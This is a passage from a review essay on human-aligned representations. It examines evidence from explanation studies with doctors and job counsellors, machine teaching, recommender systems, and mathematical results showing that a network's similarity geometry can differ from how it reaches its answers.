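Liu and colleagues considered and rejected an easier way to find convincing examples. A developer could leave an accurate classifier alone and train a second model purely on similarity judgements to choose the examples. They call this persuasion rather than justification, because the examples would look right but come from a space that played no part in the prediction.

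A classifier might predict pneumonia because of a marker that one hospital puts on its X-rays, as with the network that reacted to a ruler beside a mole. If the second model then found a pneumonia case with very similar lungs, a doctor would naturally think the lungs, rather than the marker, were the reason for the prediction. Using a model retrained with AligNet to illustrate a different model's predictions could mislead people in the same way.

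This is why Liu and colleagues wanted a single space for classifying pictures and finding examples. A shared space removes one source of unfaithfulness but does not guarantee a faithful explanation. The joint model could still place two X-rays together largely because of the hospital marker, while the person looking at them notices only the lungs.

Even a faithful example can mislead when the prediction is wrong, because the program selects the members of the wrong class that most resemble the picture. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested an alternative with 98 English speakers and handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants judged whether each of 36 predictions, half of them wrong, was correct. One group saw the digit's three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. The other saw three typical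 examples of that class, which were further from the digit but closer to the class average.

Typical examples made errors easier to spot. On a five-point scale of how correct a prediction seemed, people gave wrong predictions an average of 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with nearest neighbours. Ratings of correct predictions were almost identical (4.33 and 4.35). A badly written 4 that the model misclassifies as a 6 may look like some badly written 6s but not like an ordinary one, which would explain the difference. Human-aligned distances would presumably make a program better at finding these misleading 6s, so a developer who wants people to catch errors may need to show them something other than the closest match.

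Examples can also be too similar to show much about the model. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants rated software that classifies railway scenes as dangerous or not. They first saw five pictures that had activated the software in a similar way to the scene in question. The researchers warned them that very similar pictures don't show whether the software would recognise anything else.

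### Similar cases in the hands of doctors

Liu and colleagues hoped their results would encourage tests with medical experts. Doctors have since tried programs that find similar cases, but the programs in the studies below were not trained on human similarity judgements. These studies therefore test the general idea of showing similar cases, not the benefit of alignment.

Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, asked one expert and eight residents to diagnose 100 skin lesions each. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same lesions again, this time while seeing the six most similar images and their diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84%.

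Much of this gain may have come from the diagnoses attached to the images. The nearest image had the right diagnosis 84% of the time on average across the seven types of lesion, so a resident who copied that diagnosis would probably have done about as well. If so, the program helped mainly by supplying a diagnosis, and showing only the most likely diagnosis might have worked equally well. Gassner and colleagues mention an earlier study whose users came to prefer a list of probabilities to similar images.

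Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, tested commercial software for finding similar lung scans. They report in the abstract that two residents' accuracy tended to increase from 35.7% to 53.6% with the software, but the two figures come from different patients. For the same 14 patients, the two residents together got 10 of 28 diagnoses right without the software and 13 of 28 with it six weeks later. All three additional correct diagnoses came from one resident. The study had too few cases to show whether the software helped.

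### Training a representation directly for good decisions

Similarity judgements are an indirect route to better decisions. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, instead trained representations on the decisions people made when they saw them. The goal is to minimise

Σ ℓ(*y*, *h*(*φ*(*x*)))

where *φ* turns a case *x* into a representation, *h* is the person's decision on seeing it, *y* is the right answer, and ℓ is the cost of a mistake. The difficulty is that training needs to know how a small change in the representation would change the decision, and nobody can calculate that for a person. Hilgard and colleagues therefore trained a small network to stand in for the person, in a repeating cycle:

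1. People make decisions using the current representation.
2. The stand-in network learns to imitate those decisions.
3. The program adjusts the representation until the stand-in makes fewer mistakes.

In the first experiment, each case was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions that formed an X or an O when seen from the right angle. The program chose the angle, and 12 computer science students said which letter they saw, without ever learning whether they were right. Their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, and nine of them reached 100%. A machine classifier could be fully accurate from the initial angle, which people found unreadable, so a representation that is good for a machine can be nearly useless to a person. The best angle also varied between people. For example, any angle at which many points line up might work for someone who associates an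 X with straight lines.

In the second experiment, online workers made about 6,000 decisions on whether to approve real loan applications. They saw the data alongside a computer-generated face that represented an algorithmic assistant, and the program learned which expressions led to good decisions. Accuracy was 57.5% without advice and 69% with the trained face, which was 99% of the accuracy people reached when they saw the model's predicted probability. The model alone was 73% accurate.

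The face conveyed more than the predicted decision, since accuracy fell when the researchers swapped faces between applications for which the stand-in network predicted the same decision. Participants who saw the face also reported relying more on their own reading of the data. Of these participants, 83% said they had used the data at least as much as the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw the predicted probability.

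These representations were useful but not human-aligned in the sense used here, because the training did not require human-like distances. They were also not very legible, since a participant could hardly have said what a slightly more trustworthy expression meant about an applicant's income. The method can also be abused. In the first round, when the faces were still random, participants did worse than those with no advice, so people followed the expressions even when they meant nothing. Hilgard and colleagues warn that a system trained to influence decisions may serve goals other than the user's. A lender could use the same method to train a face that gets more loans approved.

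### Machines that teach people

Alignment has a clearer role when a machine chooses examples for a person to learn from. Peterson and colleagues had found that people learn categories more easily when the categories follow human-aligned distances. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) directly varied the alignment between a machine teacher and a human student.

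Teacher and student each had a grid of the same items, which were either blank cells or drawings of dinosaurs. The categories filled either the quadrants or the columns of the grid. The teacher knew all the categories and revealed one labelled example of each, choosing the item at the category's centre on its own grid. The student then had to label everything else. To reduce alignment, the researchers shuffled items on the teacher's grid. An item at the centre of a category on the teacher's grid could then be at the category's edge on the student's, making it a poor guide to the rest.

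The experiment had 480 participants, with 20 in each of 24 conditions. Students generally did better with more aligned teachers. When the categories were columns, the correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs (*p* = 0.027). For the blank cells it was 0.59, which is not significant with only six levels of alignment. Some participants seemed not to expect columns and filled in the grid with other patterns, such as tiles.

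Sucholutsky and colleagues also report that greater alignment can make up for gaps in a teacher's knowledge. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 helped students about as much as one that was wrong about 40% of the items but had an alignment of 0.8. If this held in general, making a tutoring program more human-like might help students more than making it more accurate.

But all the human experiments used error-free teachers, because testing every combination would have cost too much. To simulate errors, the researchers randomly changed some answers in the answer key afterwards and marked the students' work again. The trade-off is therefore largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a student of a well-aligned teacher gets 80% of items right in a task with four categories. If 40% of the answers in the key change at random, the student's expected score falls to about 51%. An error-free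 but misaligned teacher whose students score 51% then counts as equally good.

Real errors might affect students differently. With only one example per category, a single wrong label could lead a student to get a whole quadrant wrong, and a student who noticed something odd might stop trusting the teacher. The experiment supports the claim that people learn more from examples that suit their own representation, at least when similarity means little more than position on a grid. It doesn't establish how much accuracy a developer should give up to provide such examples.

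### When a clear explanation makes decisions worse

In all these experiments, people had little reason to disagree with what they saw, but professionals often have firm beliefs of their own. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors assess whether newly unemployed people are likely to be out of work for a year or more. In this study, "representation" means a belief about how a characteristic affects the outcome, not a model's internal code.

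Six job centres took part from October 2019 to June 2020. At all six, a model rated each person's risk as low, medium or high, and counsellors could accept or replace the rating. The researchers randomly chose three centres, with 79 counsellors, to receive explanations as well. These listed the six characteristics that had most influenced the rating, according to a widely used method called SHAP. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres saw only the rating and the risk score behind it.

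Wan and colleagues looked for conflicts between the model and counsellors by comparing the characteristics that predicted the model's ratings with those that predicted counsellors' changes to those ratings in the group without explanations. One notable conflict was over university education, which the model associated with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

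The analysis covered 5,728 high-risk ratings and compared the counsellors' final assessments with what later happened. Counsellors who saw an explanation that did not mention university education were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who saw no explanation, and when the explanation did mention it, they were a further 10.4 points less accurate. Most of this additional loss came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew attention to the disagreement and away from other relevant facts.

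With only three centres in each group, differences between the centres may explain some of the general 3.5-point drop. They are less likely to explain the additional loss, because the researchers measured it by comparing cases with and without the conflict at the same centres. The researchers also inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their behaviour rather than asking them.

Every counsellor knows what a university education is, so the explanation was about as easy to understand as it could be, but it still made decisions worse. Human-like distances would probably not have helped. Even if the model's distances had perfectly matched the counsellors' sense of which candidates were similar, its predictions could still have conflicted with their belief about whether a degree makes long-term unemployment more likely. Training the model to match that belief would have removed the conflict, but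 probably also made the model less accurate, since overriding its high-risk ratings generally made assessments less accurate.

Giving people more information about the task itself may work better than explaining the model. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared one-sentence explanations of an AI system's suggestions with information about the situation the system was responding to, using data from 180 participants. Both led to equal agreement on final decisions, but people who saw the context relied less on the system in cases where they shouldn't have relied on it, and better identified the conditions in which it went wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers took the results for context alone from their earlier experiments.

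## Do human-aligned representations improve recommendations?

Whether a recommendation is good depends on the person's taste and what they want at that moment, unlike a diagnosis, which is right or wrong. For example, a viewer who loved one Batman film may not want to watch six more. Recommenders trained on people's similarity judgements produce lists that people see as more alike, and people would rather try items from these lists than random ones. For films, however, a method that had learned only from users' ratings did about as well. No recommender built on a network like AligNet's appears to have been tested with users, so the evidence for human-aligned representations here comes from simpler systems.

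### Bought together or seen as alike

Most recommenders learn from behaviour. The standard approach, collaborative filtering, starts with a table of which customers chose which items and needs no description of the items themselves. In the simplest version, two items are similar if the same customers chose both. An invented example shows how this differs from human similarity:

| | Kettle A | Kettle B | Tea |
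|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Customer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Customer 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The columns for kettle A and tea have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The columns for the two kettles have a similarity of 0 because nobody bought both, although most people would say that the kettles are far more alike than kettle A and tea.

Many recommenders use matrix factorisation instead, which gives each customer and each item a short list of numbers. The program predicts how well an item suits a customer by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Training adjusts the numbers to reproduce the table as closely as possible. If each customer and item has only one number, the best fit here is 0.5 for every customer, 1 for each kettle and 2 for tea. The kettles now have identical representations because both go with tea. This is closer to how people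 see them, but the program also predicts that someone who has just bought one kettle is equally interested in the other, even though few people need two.

Similarity also depends on what the person is looking for. Anderton, Metrikov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections* that someone who likes aubergine parmesan might want an Indian aubergine dish, which shares its main ingredient, or lasagne, which comes from the same cuisine. They asked people which of two films would better substitute for one that had sold out, and let them answer "neither".

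### How well do current embeddings match people's judgements?

Recommenders can't use behaviour to judge an item that nobody has chosen yet, so they also compare items by their descriptions and pictures, often with general-purpose embedding models. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) tested how closely 12 such models match human judgements. On a public website, 115 people each made 25 choices between two pairs of words or pictures, picking the pair whose members were more similar in meaning. The researchers checked whether each model gave the chosen pair the higher cosine similarity.

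Guessing would score 50%. The seven text models scored between 57% and 69% on pairs of words. The five models that handle both text and images scored between 52% and 57% across all types of comparison. They did best on pairs of pictures and worst on pairs of words, where some fell below 50%.

People hardly agreed with one another either, so these scores may be less poor than they look. When exactly two people judged a comparison, they gave the same answer 53% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056. For comparisons with exactly three answers, a similar measure was 0.077. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues paired words at random, so people often had to choose between two pairs that had little in common.

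But the kappa values probably understate agreement on the word pairs. Most comparisons with so few answers must have mixed words with pictures, because comparisons of only words or only pictures averaged about ten answers each. Where 11 or more people answered, the typical split was roughly 72% to 28%. A model that always predicted the majority answer would match about 72% of individual answers, so the best text model's 69% may be close to the limit.

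The benchmark tests only similarity judgements, and no participant saw a recommendation. Li and colleagues suggest that mismatches between models and people could cause persistent ranking errors, but a model that matched every human judgement of similarity might still recommend a kettle to someone who already has one.

### Training a recommender on similarity judgements

In *Learning to Recommend Similar Items from Human Judgements*, Trattner and Jannach (2020) went on to test the recommendations themselves. They studied "more like this" lists, which show the same items to everyone viewing a given recipe or film. Crowdworkers first rated the similarity of pairs of recipes or pairs of films from 1 to 5. More than half of the crowdworkers failed an attention check, leaving 1,539 ratings for recipes and 1,395 for films.

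The researchers computed the similarity of each pair in 17 ways for recipes and 20 ways for films, then combined these measures:

predicted similarity = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *β*<sub>*f*</sub> sim<sub>*f*</sub>(*i*, *j*)

Here sim<sub>*f*</sub> is one measure, such as the overlap in genre between films *i* and *j*, and *β*<sub>*f*</sub> is its weight. Ridge regression fitted the weights to predict people's ratings. This resembles Peterson's method, except that each term is a complete similarity measure rather than a single network feature. The table shows how well the combined model and some of the individual measures correlated with people's ratings.

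| Films | Correlation | Recipes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 0.56 | Ingredients | 0.56 |
| Tags added by users | 0.49 | Cooking directions | 0.54 |
| Users' ratings | 0.37 | Title | 0.50 |
| Release date | 0.37 | Image | 0.44 |
| All measures combined | 0.60 | All measures combined | 0.66 |

The "users' ratings" row comes from matrix factorisation of ratings on MovieLens, a film website run by academics. The factorisation predicted perceived similarity no better than the films' release dates did, which supports the distinction between films that the same people like and films that people see as similar.

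People were not good at saying what their own judgements depended on. The crowdworkers reported that a recipe's picture mattered much more to them than its cooking directions, but the directions predicted their ratings better. The image measures were fairly crude and may have missed some of the ways people used the pictures. Still, a developer who only asked users what makes two recipes similar could easily build the wrong measure.

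### More useful, or only more alike?

New participants, 349 for recipes and 837 for films, then judged recommendations. Each participant saw five recommendations for each of five reference items, with all the recommendations chosen by the same method. They rated each recommendation on how similar it was to the reference item and how likely they were to try it, then rated the list as a whole.

For recipes, people found the lists most similar to the reference recipe when they came from the combined model or from the models based only on titles, ingredients or directions. People were also more willing to try recipes chosen by the combined, title and ingredient models than recipes chosen at random. The gain was modest, since every method, including random choice, averaged between 3 and 4 on the five-point scale. Trattner and Jannach counted only the answers of people who wanted to try the reference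 recipe, to whom a similar dish should appeal most.

For films, four methods did best on both similarity and people's interest in watching, with no significant differences between them. Two were combined models, one used tags, and one used only MovieLens ratings. The ratings-based method scored highest on interest, even though it used no information about the films' content and no similarity judgements.

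This is surprising, because ratings had only weakly predicted how similar people found pairs of films. A likely explanation is that a recommender shows only an item's closest neighbours. Ratings may be bad at ordering loosely related films but good at finding the few that are most alike, such as sequels with the same fans, and a correlation across all pairs would not show this.

One of the two combined models used only information about the films themselves, such as plot and genre. Its success suggests that similarity judgements could help with new films, which have no ratings or tags yet.

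Greater perceived similarity made recommendations more useful than random or poorly matched lists. Among the better methods, there is no evidence that adding similarity judgements helped further. Lists of closely matching items also seemed less varied and less surprising, which is a drawback for people who want to discover something new. The methods did not differ significantly in how likely people were to use such recommendations again.

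Two earlier film studies that Trattner and Jannach describe support a similar view. Yao and Harper collected over 23,000 judgements of film pairs, asking how similar the films were and whether people would recommend the second to someone who liked the first. They found that similarity and relevance can conflict. Wang and colleagues tested personalised recommendations with 79 people. Using human similarity judgements to weight film features improved a content-based recommender, but participants rated collaborative filtering highest for quality.

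### Do similarity scores show how varied a list looks?

Recommenders also use similarity to keep lists varied. The usual measure, intra-list similarity, averages the similarity of every pair of items in a list. Developers treat a low average as a sign of variety, but this works only if their similarity measure matches the similarity people perceive.

In *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, Jesse, Bauer and Jannach checked this in four studies with 531 attentive participants. In two studies, they computed similarity from representations learned by matrix factorisation of users' ratings. In the other two, they used genre for films, or ingredients and cooking directions for recipes. The table shows how diverse participants found the lists, on a scale from 1 to 5.

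| Similarity of the list, according to the measure | Films, learned from ratings | Recipes, learned from ratings | Films, genre | Recipes, ingredients and directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.05 | 4.31 | 4.09 | 4.02 |
| Medium | 4.12 | 4.16 | 4.11 | 4.03 |
| High | 3.17 | 4.22 | 3.82 | 3.46 |

Representations learned from ratings tracked perceived diversity for films but not for recipes, while the descriptive measures tracked it for recipes but not for films. Even where a measure worked, people noticed only the most uniform list and could not tell lists of low and medium uniformity apart.

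The two failures are less certain than the successes. The genre study had only 55 participants, and its results pointed in the expected direction. In the recipe study based on ratings, measured similarity varied less across the lists (0.38 to 0.44) than it did across the film lists (0.37 to 0.46), so there was less for people to notice. Jesse and colleagues conclude that developers should validate their similarity measure for each use, which seems right whatever caused the failures.

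The researchers also asked people how easy it was to choose an item and how confident they were that they would like it. In the two larger studies, neither answer differed significantly between lists, even though people rated an all-Batman list at only 2.37 for diversity. So a measure can match people's perceptions without detectably affecting their choices.

### Generalising as people do

A recommender could also draw conclusions from someone's choices as a person would. Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths (2020), in *Recommendation as Generalization*, compared recommendation with learning a new word from examples. A child who hears three objects called "fep" has to work out what else is a fep, much as a music service has to find what else belongs with three songs.

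Their main model treats every existing playlist as a possible answer. The probability that song *y* belongs with the observed songs *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*y* | *h*) *P*(*h* | *x*)

where *h* is a playlist. A playlist becomes more probable if it contains all the observed songs, and more so if it is short, because its likelihood depends on 1/size raised to the power of the number of songs. Suppose a song appears both in a playlist of 10 songs and in a list of 1,000 rock songs. The short playlist is then 100 times as likely to have produced it. After three songs that are in both lists, the factor is a million. The model therefore generalises widely from one example and narrowly from several. (The full model also takes account of popularity and gives some playlists more weight from the start.)

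The researchers compared this model with two kinds of collaborative filtering and a model based on typical playlists, using about 100,000 music playlists and the books rated by about 50,000 readers. In the first experiment, 47 people completed playlists and 40 completed reading lists, choosing from 21 items after seeing one to five examples. The playlist-weighing model and the simpler kind of collaborative filtering, which looks for items that often appear together, predicted individual choices about equally well. But the playlist-weighing model better reproduced how often people chose items from the same list, the same genre and other genres.

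In the second experiment, people compared ten recommendations from each model, presented as the suggestions of four friends. They chose the playlist-weighing model's set as the best most often, for both music and books. When other participants rated the items one at a time, they rated this model's recommendations highest for music, but those from the simpler kind of collaborative filtering highest for books. Bourgin and colleagues suggest that the book data suited their model less well because each reading list contained everything a user had rated, including books they disliked.

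This is good evidence that ideas from psychology can improve recommendations, but weak evidence about whether human-aligned representations can. The playlist-weighing model used a factorised version of the same behavioural data as its competitors, and none of the models learned from similarity judgements. Human-like and behavioural methods can overlap. Bourgin and colleagues point out that the simpler kind of collaborative filtering is in some cases identical to a well-known psychological theory of how people categorise things. Participants also judged recommendations for a stranger rather than choosing for themselves.

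### Do users understand why they see a recommendation?

In the user studies by Trattner and Jannach, Jesse and colleagues, and Bourgin and colleagues, participants judged whether items were similar, varied or appealing. The studies did not measure interpretability, that is, whether people knew why the program had chosen the items or could predict what it would choose next.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) came closer in *What Are We Optimizing For?*, which surveyed 445 MovieLens users. Each user rated four lists of 12 films, three from deep-learning recommenders and one from an older method. Users rated transparency by how well they understood why the films had been recommended. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

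| Recommender | Type | Transparency | Match with interests | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | Older, matrix factorisation | 3.59 | 3.28 | 3.50 |
| NCF | Deep learning | 3.52 | 3.21 | 3.46 |
| UU-CF | Older, finds similar users | 3.25 | 3.01 | 3.16 |
| GLocal-K | Deep learning | 3.20 | 2.88 | 3.14 |
| BERT4Rec | Deep learning, attention | 2.93 | 2.81 | 3.12 |
| SSE-PT | Deep learning, attention | 2.40 | 2.82 | 3.13 |

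BERT4Rec and SSE-PT ranked last for transparency, although Sun and colleagues describe both as letting people trace the reasons for a recommendation. An engineer can see which of the films a user has watched counted most by inspecting the models' attention scores, which are the weights given to each film. But survey participants saw only the recommended films and links to their details, so the survey did not test whether seeing the scores would have helped. The result does show that a model is not automatically clear to its users just because its workings can be inspected.

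The ratings also measure perceived rather than actual understanding. The models rank almost the same on transparency as on matching users' interests. People may simply find a recommendation easy to explain when it suits them, whatever the program's actual reason for it. Only 14% of the users who received the survey replied. None of the six models was human-aligned, so the results cannot show whether alignment would improve transparency.

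### Profiles that people can read and edit

Describing the user in words is a more direct way to make a recommender understandable. *SteerEval* (2026) notes that most recommenders built on written profiles are about as accurate as existing systems, and that their main intended benefit is transparency. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes how a user could delete a wrongly inferred dislike from the profile or add an interest in horror films. However, *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) warns that a readable profile may reveal sensitive preferences.

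Features with recognisable meanings can also emerge without written profiles. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a recommender trained only on users' interactions with items. Many of the autoencoder's units corresponded to recognisable concepts, and activating one steered recommendations towards its concept. Behavioural data can evidently contain human concepts even when nobody has supplied similarity judgements. However, the researchers identified these concepts from existing information about the items, not by asking users.

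Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users make requests in ordinary language, such as "movies with inclement weather". Their program scores film *i* for user *u* with request *r* as

score(*u*, *i*, *r*) = usual score(*u*, *i*) + *w* · *v*(*u*, *i*, *r*)

where *v* is how well the film fits the request and *w* is how much the request counts. In practice, they replaced each score with the film's rank, which worked better. Asking a language model to judge every film for every request would be too slow. Instead, they collected 220,000 such judgements in advance and trained embeddings to imitate them. AligNet likewise trains on a larger model's imitation of human judgements, but these judgements concern what a person would want and not what looks alike.

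Carroll and colleagues tested 19 users of the film site Letterboxd. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films with genre and decade filters, and another eight with the filters plus written requests. On seven-point scales, written requests raised users' sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films that people had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. The share they marked as interesting was 16% with requests and 14% without, which is not a significant difference. The study did not test whether users understood how the program interpreted their requests, and people can feel in control without understanding this.

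Meta has deployed readable profiles on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers a list of interests from a person's activity, shows some of them in plain language and lets the person add or remove entries. In a review by 393 users, about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests were accurate. Of the entries users rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being interested in them, a familiar weakness of inferring interests from behaviour.

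Guo and colleagues call this accuracy "legibility", but it differs from knowing what a representation responds to. The users judged whether "painting" described them, not which videos the entry would lead Instagram to show, so someone could approve every entry and still be unable to predict the next recommendation.

The evidence that the entries affect recommendations is stronger. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway, so the researchers randomly assigned users to versions of the system with progressively more of the parts that act on added interests switched off. Switching off all of these parts lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Of this, 13.7 points came from the part that searches for matching videos, 11.1 from reserved places near the top of the feed, and 8.7 from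 a boost in ranking.

The experiment shows that an added interest changes what people see, which few studies of explanations establish. It doesn't show that the profile fully explains why any particular video is recommended, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the system's other internal representations remain hidden. The profile is somewhat like the named concepts in a bottleneck model that also has hundreds of unnamed units.

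It is also unclear whether people prefer the resulting recommendations. Users liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. These comparisons were not randomised, so other differences between the videos could explain the results. People may also add interests they would like to have, such as painting, and then find they would rather watch something else.

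## Does a human-like geometry mean human-like reasoning?

Guo and colleagues switched off parts of Meta's system and watched the recommendations change, which showed that an added interest affects what people see. Research on human-aligned representations rarely includes such a test. It usually compares distances, and a close match alone does not show that the model reaches its answers for the same reasons as a person.

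A human-like geometry doesn't imply human-like reasoning, as a very small network shows. The network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and it only copies its input. It is linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up. It processes three items, *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 1) and *c* = (1, 1). In the simplest version, the hidden units also copy the input, so *c* is equally far from *a* and *b*. Tripling the first hidden unit's value and dividing it by three in the output layer leaves the output unchanged, but in the hidden layer *a* becomes (3, 0) and *c* becomes (3, 1), while *b* stays at (0, 1). One can do the same to the second unit instead. The table shows the distances in the hidden layer.

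| Pair | Plain copy | First unit tripled | Second unit tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*–*b* | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| *a*–*c* | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *b*–*c* | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All three networks give the same output for every possible input, so no user could tell them apart by their answers. But the odd one out is *b* when the first unit is tripled and *a* when the second is tripled. If people grouped *a* with *c*, the network with the first unit tripled would match them on this triplet, and the one with the second unit tripled would not.

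The function can also change while the geometry stays the same. Suppose we keep the hidden layer with the first unit tripled, where *a* and *c* are closest, and replace the output layer with one that returns only the second unit's value. The output is now 0 for *a* and 1 for both *b* and *c*. A program that explained the answer for *c* by showing its nearest neighbour would show *a*, which gets the opposite answer.

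Whether the geometry of a representation helps explain a program's output depends on how the program gets from one to the other. A nearest-neighbour classifier or a "more like this" list works directly from the distances between items, so stretching the space can change its output. The distances are then part of the reason for the output, though they don't explain why two items are close. Most classifiers instead have a trained output layer, which can undo a stretch or give a whole direction no weight.

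### Many geometries for one function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends. Write *W*<sub>1</sub> for the weights into the hidden layer and *W*<sub>2</sub> for the weights out of it, so that the output is *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, one can make the replacements

*W*<sub>1</sub> → *QW*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> → *W*<sub>2</sub>*Q*<sup>−1</sup>

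and the function stays the same, because *Q*<sup>−1</sup>*Q* cancels. Tripling the first unit is the case where *Q* has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Other choices of *Q* rotate or shear the space.

Two-layer linear networks can provably have the same function with different geometries and the same geometry with different functions. Unless something else constrains the weights, the hidden layer's representations can take almost any arrangement. In one demonstration, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and some weights solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant. In another, networks moved through weight settings that all compute the same function, and the correlations between similarity matrices rose and fell unpredictably.

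Something similar works in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 of the digits resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an elephant, and Braun and colleagues do not discuss how a network might arrive at such a solution. Their proofs show what a similarity score cannot guarantee, but not how often it is misleading.

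### Three ways to change a nonlinear network's geometry

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Many of these use ReLU neurons, which pass on their total input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Theiss and colleagues take the known ways of changing a network's weights without changing its function and prove that, in the hidden layer, they all come down to three operations:

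- **Scaling.** Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.
- **Duplication.** Replace a neuron with several copies and share its outgoing weights among them.
- **Addition.** Add neurons that have no effect on the output, either because their outgoing weights are zero or because they cancel one another out.

To see what this does to the geometry, take the sum of products that Peterson's study used to measure similarity. For items *i* and *j*, it splits into two sums:

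*s*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>essential</sub> *γ*<sub>*k*</sub> *f*<sub>*ik*</sub> *f*<sub>*jk*</sub> + Σ<sub>auxiliary</sub> *γ*<sub>*k*</sub> *u*<sub>*ik*</sub> *u*<sub>*jk*</sub>

The essential features *f* come from the neurons needed to compute the function, and the auxiliary features *u* come from neurons whose contributions cancel out or are not used. Scaling can set each weight *γ* to any positive value.

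The first sum has the same form as Peterson's reweighted similarity. If Peterson's weights are positive, a developer can build them into a ReLU network by multiplying neuron *k*'s incoming weights by √*w*<sub>*k*</sub> and dividing its outgoing weights by the same amount. The network's distances would then match people's similarity judgements far better, but its answers would stay the same. This change can make the distances more useful for choosing examples, but it isn't evidence that the model has begun to classify animals as people do.

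Theiss and colleagues demonstrate the auxiliary part with a classic problem called XOR. The network receives two numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to say whether they differ. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden neurons from random starting points. Of these, 296 reached a near-perfect solution, and the solutions fell into six types in two families. One of them computes

|*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>|/√2 − 1/√2

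which is 0.71 when the inputs differ and −0.71 when they match. Its family gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1) the same hidden representation and keeps (1, −1) and (−1, 1) apart. The other family does the opposite, for example by computing 1/√2 − |*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>|/√2. Both get all four cases right, but their similarity matrices are nearly uncorrelated. These networks needed no tampering, since ordinary training produced both families.

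The two families compute different functions, because their answers diverge on inputs other than the four in the task. So Theiss and colleagues also ran a test that kept the function exactly fixed. They took a network from one family, added a neuron from the other with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicated that neuron and scaled up both copies. The network's similarity matrix became more like the other family's.

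Suppose we add one neuron to the network above that responds only to (1, 1), with its incoming weights multiplied by ten and its output connected to nothing. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which used to share a representation, are now about 14 apart, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are still 2 apart. The new neuron dominates the geometry even though it cannot affect any answer.

With enough neurons, a network's similarity matrix can match a chosen target, such as a table of human similarity judgements, almost perfectly without changing the function the network computes. Theiss and colleagues prove this for almost any set of *P* images that each have more than *P* pixels. One version of the network has a similarity matrix whose correlation with the target is arbitrarily close to 1, while another version with exactly the same function gets arbitrarily close to −1. This takes at most *P*(*P* − 1)/2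 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum, or 4,949 for 100 images. The result covers networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't transfer directly to modern image models, but those models have plenty of spare neurons.

### Why real networks have less freedom

The same two papers contain the best reply to this worry. Unusual geometries tend to need large weights, which training usually discourages. In the copying network, the squared weights sum to 4 in the plain version and to 11.1 when one unit is tripled. Minimizing this sum restores the plain version, in which *c* is equally far from *a* and *b*, and this suits the task because it treats the two inputs alike.

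Braun and colleagues prove that, in two-layer linear networks, minimising either the total size of the weights or the combined size of the hidden activity and outgoing weights leaves only one possible similarity matrix. The training data alone determine it. They also give a reason why a brain or a computer might end up there. Suppose random errors creep into the weights. Large hidden values magnify errors in the outgoing weights, and large outgoing weights magnify errors in the incoming ones, so the expected loss depends on the sum

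‖*W*<sub>1</sub>*X*‖² + ‖*W*<sub>2</sub>‖²

where *X* contains the inputs. A network that copes best with such errors therefore has the geometry that its task dictates. Surprisingly, neither accuracy on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs has this effect. Both leave the geometry free.

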